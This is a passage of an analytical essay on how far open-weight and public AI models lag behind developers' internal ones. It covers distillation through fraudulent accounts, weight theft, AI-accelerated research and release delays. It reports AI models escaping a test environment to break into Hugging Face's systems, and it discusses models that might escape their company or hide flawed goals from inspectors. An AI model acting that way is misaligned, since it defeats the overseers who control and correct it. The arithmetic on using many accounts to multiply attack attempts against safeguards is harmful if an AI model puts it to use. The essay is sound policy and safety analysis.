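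In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through proxy services that resell access. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and near-identical prompts.

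Distillation shortens the open-weight lag but not the internal lead, because it requires querying the model, and outsiders can't query an internal one. Distillation can start almost as soon as a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic has built classifiers that detect distillation, shares warning signs with other developers and cloud providers, and checks certain kinds of account more strictly. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful as training material. Bans alone don't achieve much. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned.

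These networks could also help people attack safeguards. If each account allowed 120 harmful tries, Burzyński and colleagues' attacker would not finish its second training step with one account, but 20,000 accounts would give it 2.4 million tries, or 37,500 steps. A real attacker would probably get fewer tries per account, because requests about weapons are much easier to detect than the harmless-looking prompts of a distillation campaign. But a well-funded group would have plenty of accounts.

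The share of the catch-up due to distillation is disputed. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances "depend in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but does not estimate the share. It also has an interest in the claim, because it supports US export controls on advanced chips, and Chinese progress would not be evidence that the controls have failed if it comes from copying. Fortune (2026) points out that the line between illicit distillation and standard industry practice is blurred. Anthropic itself calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, which developers routinely apply to their own models.

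Followers have other ways to catch up. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one company makes an advance and the others identify, reverse-engineer and reproduce it, with distillation speeding up the process. Anthropic's numbers also fit poorly with the idea that distilling Claude was the main cause of their progress. MiniMax collected about four-fifths of the exchanges, but the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from other companies. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model in early July, was not among the three companies Anthropic accused. Z.ai could still have distilled another model, or Claude without Anthropic noticing.

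More recently, the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Claude Fable, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot had only about 18 days of public access to Fable 5 before it released Kimi K3 on 16 July, because Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June and then again from 1 July. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that 18 days is enough to collect material for the last stage of training, but Fable's answers can't have shaped much of the earlier training.

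The Decoder suggests that distillation from Claude could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. If so, safety classifiers both stop users from getting harmful answers and keep those answers out of rivals' training data.

Later evidence counts against this. Kimi K3.1 Pro largely closed the gap less than four months later, even though Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from its training. Moonshot evidently got most of the missing ability another way, perhaps through general improvements in coding and long tasks. Blocked answers may have delayed Moonshot, but only by months.

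### Theft of weights

Someone who stole the weights of a developer's internal testing model would not have to wait *h* + *l* months. If the thief then published the weights, nobody else would have to wait either.

The thief would also gain advantages that attackers don't get by catching up in ability alone. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so a stolen copy of one would let an attacker study the internals of the other. Attack algorithms that need the target's weights, like those Claude wrote in *Claudini*, would then work on a copy of a closed product. When attacking the product itself, the thief would still face its safety classifiers, which are separate systems, and any repairs the developer had already made.

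There seems to be no publicly documented theft of a leading closed model's weights. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay by an author at the AI Futures Project, raises the possibility that outsiders could steal the weights or that a model could escape from the company by itself. The closest documented cases are much smaller. Through the fraudulent accounts, Anthropic's rivals obtained answers from its models but not the weights. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 escaped a test environment, which is different from copying a model's weights out of the company.

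The lack of documented model thefts is only weak evidence that none have happened. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might never notice. The incentive to steal grows with the lead, since a model years ahead of anything public is worth much more than one that attackers could match in a few months.

### Computing power and AI-assisted research

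Leading developers can use their revenue to buy more computing power than followers can afford. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of the acceleration came from Anthropic growing faster than OpenAI and becoming a larger share of the total. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep that up.

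In its November 2026 assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration at the time, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

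Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main measurement. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

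The public cannot check the strongest part of METR's case because Anthropic redacted most of it, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A speed-up of about a factor of 2 is a reasonable central estimate, but METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters less for red-teaming than for most other work, because an attack on a safeguard usually has a clear test of success, as GPT-Red's training did.

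By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released a few weeks earlier, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work with humans still involved. Both findings can be true if the automated parts are not the slow ones. If AI does half of the work four times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast, and less if people spend the saved time checking the results.

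*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads DeepMind, named recursive self-improvement as one of the main reasons its models are getting more capable. Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to design, train and debug its successors. This help could have become a major factor without raising the overall pace, for example by making up for slower progress elsewhere, and the situation may have changed since October. But a detailed safety report is better evidence than an executive's remark about his own products. For now, the evidence for a large speed-up comes mainly from one company.

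A developer that uses its internal model for research has a better research assistant than anyone outside, which could help it extend its lead. Outsiders get the same model only once it is on sale, and they have less computing power to run it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times the computing power of ordinary users.

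Mowshowitz also observes that the acceleration is less obvious from public models alone. Someone looking only at those could see steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, but it is what we would expect if the gap between internal and public models were growing.

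### A constant lag with faster progress

On Epoch AI's index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.4 in September 2025, a gain of about 1.1 points a month during the period METR used as its baseline. If open-weight models follow five months behind, the leader is ahead by about 5.5 points at that pace. If the leader's pace doubled and the lag stayed at five months, the lead would grow to about 11 points.

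For the first five months, open-weight developers are still repeating advances from before the acceleration, so they gain 1.1 points a month while the leader gains 2.1. The gap grows by about 1.1 points each month. After that, open-weight developers reach the faster advances and the gap stops growing, at twice its original size.

| | Old pace | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's gain per month | 1.1 points | 2.1 points |
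| Gap at a five-month lag | 5.4 points | 10.7 points |
| Follower's ARC-AGI score when the leader scores 50% | 24% | 10% |
| Lag that would keep the gap at 5.4 points | 5 months | 2.5 months |

The curve from Panfilov and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the effect on attacks. The open-weight attacker in the earlier example succeeded on 20% of requests. If its gap to the target doubled in logit units, it would succeed on 12%. An internal attack model that started as far above the target as the open-weight attacker was below it would go from a 45% success rate to 60% if its gap also doubled. A developer testing with a next-generation model would therefore find more successful attacks, and outsiders with open-weight models would find fewer, even though the lags in months stayed the same.

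A product that its developer leaves unchanged would not be protected for longer, because attackers would still match the testing model after *h* + *l* months. After that, their tools would improve twice as fast.

The table assumes that followers speed up too, after the usual delay. If they kept their old pace while the leader doubled its pace, the lag in months would also grow, from five months to 8.5 after a year. The public lag hasn't grown like this. AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell and then roughly held steady. So either open-weight developers have sped up as well, or much of the acceleration is still inside the companies and is reflected in *h*, which outsiders can't measure.

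### Who decides when a model comes out

Competition pushes developers to release sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in what Cloutier and colleagues call the agentic era, which began in 2025. The average was 120 days in the reasoning era before it and 213 days in the era before that. Frequent releases leave less time for an internal model to get far ahead of public ones. At this pace, an open-weight model that takes 4.8 months to match a closed one arrives about three closed releases later.

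In 2026 several developers delayed general release for safety reasons, usually by giving defenders access first. Anthropic did this for 63 days with Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Google did the same on a smaller scale with Gemini 4 Argon. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the model in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and the Israeli news site ynet (2026) reported that only security experts and selected partners could use it at first. General release followed on 13 October. If the defenders' head start began with the announcement, it lasted at most 13 days, which is less time than many organisations take to install an update.

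An open-weight developer can also add to the lag by delaying a release. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety work, which gave defenders extra time. The safety work seems to have helped less than the delay, since Anthropic later got past the model's safeguards easily.

The US government also restricted public access to some models. Its June export controls took Fable 5 off the market, and *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that it also restricted the public release of GPT-5.6. Outside testers first got access to GPT-5.6 about five weeks before its system card was published, but it is unclear how much of that time was due to the government and how much to OpenAI's own testing and repairs. By late September the government's approach had become more cooperative. ynet reports that President Trump brought AI executives together to sign a joint safety agreement two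 days before Google announced Argon.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently leaves out open-weight ones. A framework like this delays the models with the stronger safeguards. In tests by the non-profit SaferAI, cited in the same article, the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it received, while the closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

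Whether delaying a closed model's release also delays open-weight attackers depends on how much open-weight developers rely on distillation, which is disputed. For example, Moonshot published a model comparable to Mythos Preview 253 days after Anthropic first used Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's delay in releasing it took up 105 of those days. If Moonshot would have built its model on its own, an immediate release in February would not have changed when that model appeared. The delay would only have moved 105 days from the open-weight lag to the internal lead. If Moonshot needed answers from a released model of that strength, it could not start collecting them until June, and the delay also held back open-weight attackers by up to 105 days. In both cases, attackers who wanted to rent or jailbreak such a model had to wait the full 105 days.

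### The argument over holding models back

The argument for delaying a model's release is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws in important software, as Project Glasswing's partners did, before attackers get a model strong enough to find them. Developers can also use the time to test and repair safeguards.

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying public release may be a bad trade unless developers also delay training and internal use. The essay is mainly about catastrophic risk from AI systems that seize power, for themselves or for a small group. It considers a model that automates AI research inside a company and builds its successor, whose goals are largely determined by those of the internal model. If those goals are flawed, inspecting the successor just before public release is too late, because it may be able to appear safe and there will be strong pressure to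 release it. Delaying only public release therefore doesn't delay the most dangerous step, which is using the internal model to build its successor.

The essay also objects to the gap itself. A public that sees only weaker models can't judge what is coming or react in time. The few people with access to the strongest systems gain power over everyone else, and outside researchers can't study those systems or use them for safety work. The essay argues that sharing a model only with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, loses most of the benefits of public release. It would even prefer companies to release models close to automating AI research publicly before using them for that research.

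Evidence suggests that internal use largely escapes outside scrutiny. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines laws and proposals in the United States and the European Union. California's SB 53 covers internal use and requires quarterly summaries, but it leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined and gives officials no independent way to verify what companies report. A proposed federal law would apply its penalties only to models released outside the company. Kwon and Casper also note that internal systems often run with fewer safeguards and more access, including the ability to start training runs.

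In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned of this in November. But METR learned of it by inspecting the company, which suggests that outsiders can provide some of the scrutiny the essay argues for without a public release.

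The essay concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but it finds the effects unclear over one to five years and likely, though not certain, to be harmful beyond that. It concludes that public release looks better on most people's values "unless one is focused narrowly on human misuse risk on the timescale" of weeks to months. This concession covers most of what developers hope to gain by testing with stronger models, because jailbreaks and prompt injections are human misuse and the capability lag protects against them for a matter of months. The essay also allows that keeping the gap wide might be the best strategy against misuse, though it would be expensive and take discipline. If a company later gave up and released everything at once, defenders would face a sudden jump in what attackers could do.

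The essay is less convincing about Mythos Preview. It tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released the model soon after training, because it posed no significant risk of a global catastrophe. That may be right, but a model can do a great deal of damage without causing a global catastrophe, and in February nobody had yet fixed the flaws that the Glasswing partners later found.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

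*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) is sceptical of the prediction in its title. Dborin got the date by drawing a line through the shrinking lag since mid-2024 on one general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and extending it to zero. On that date, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on another of the firm's indexes.

Dborin had already identified the weak point, which was that much of the improvement came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other 17 benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. The flat average of just under five months across all 18 was the better forecast, and it is close to AISI's December estimate for cybersecurity.

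A straight line was also the wrong shape for the trend, because a follower that copies an advance needs time to notice it, reproduce it, train a model and publish the weights, so its lag levels off somewhere above zero. The lag would reach zero only if open-weight developers made the advances themselves, and the trend in how fast they copy can't predict whether they will. Epoch AI's comparison of countries is also a reason for caution. From 2023 until its data end, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months and never by less than four.

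Forecasts of the speed of research, by contrast, were too low. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate was well above both forecasts, though the low end of its range just meets Greenblatt's.

Cloutier and colleagues found that in each era, open-weight models took half as long as in the one before to catch up with the era's first leading closed model. They took about 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 or six in the agentic era, depending on which closed model counts as the first. Another halving would bring the next catch-up to between 2.4 and three months. However, the trend is based on only three eras, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks for each. Nobody can test whether it will continue until a closed developer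 makes another jump large enough to start a new era.
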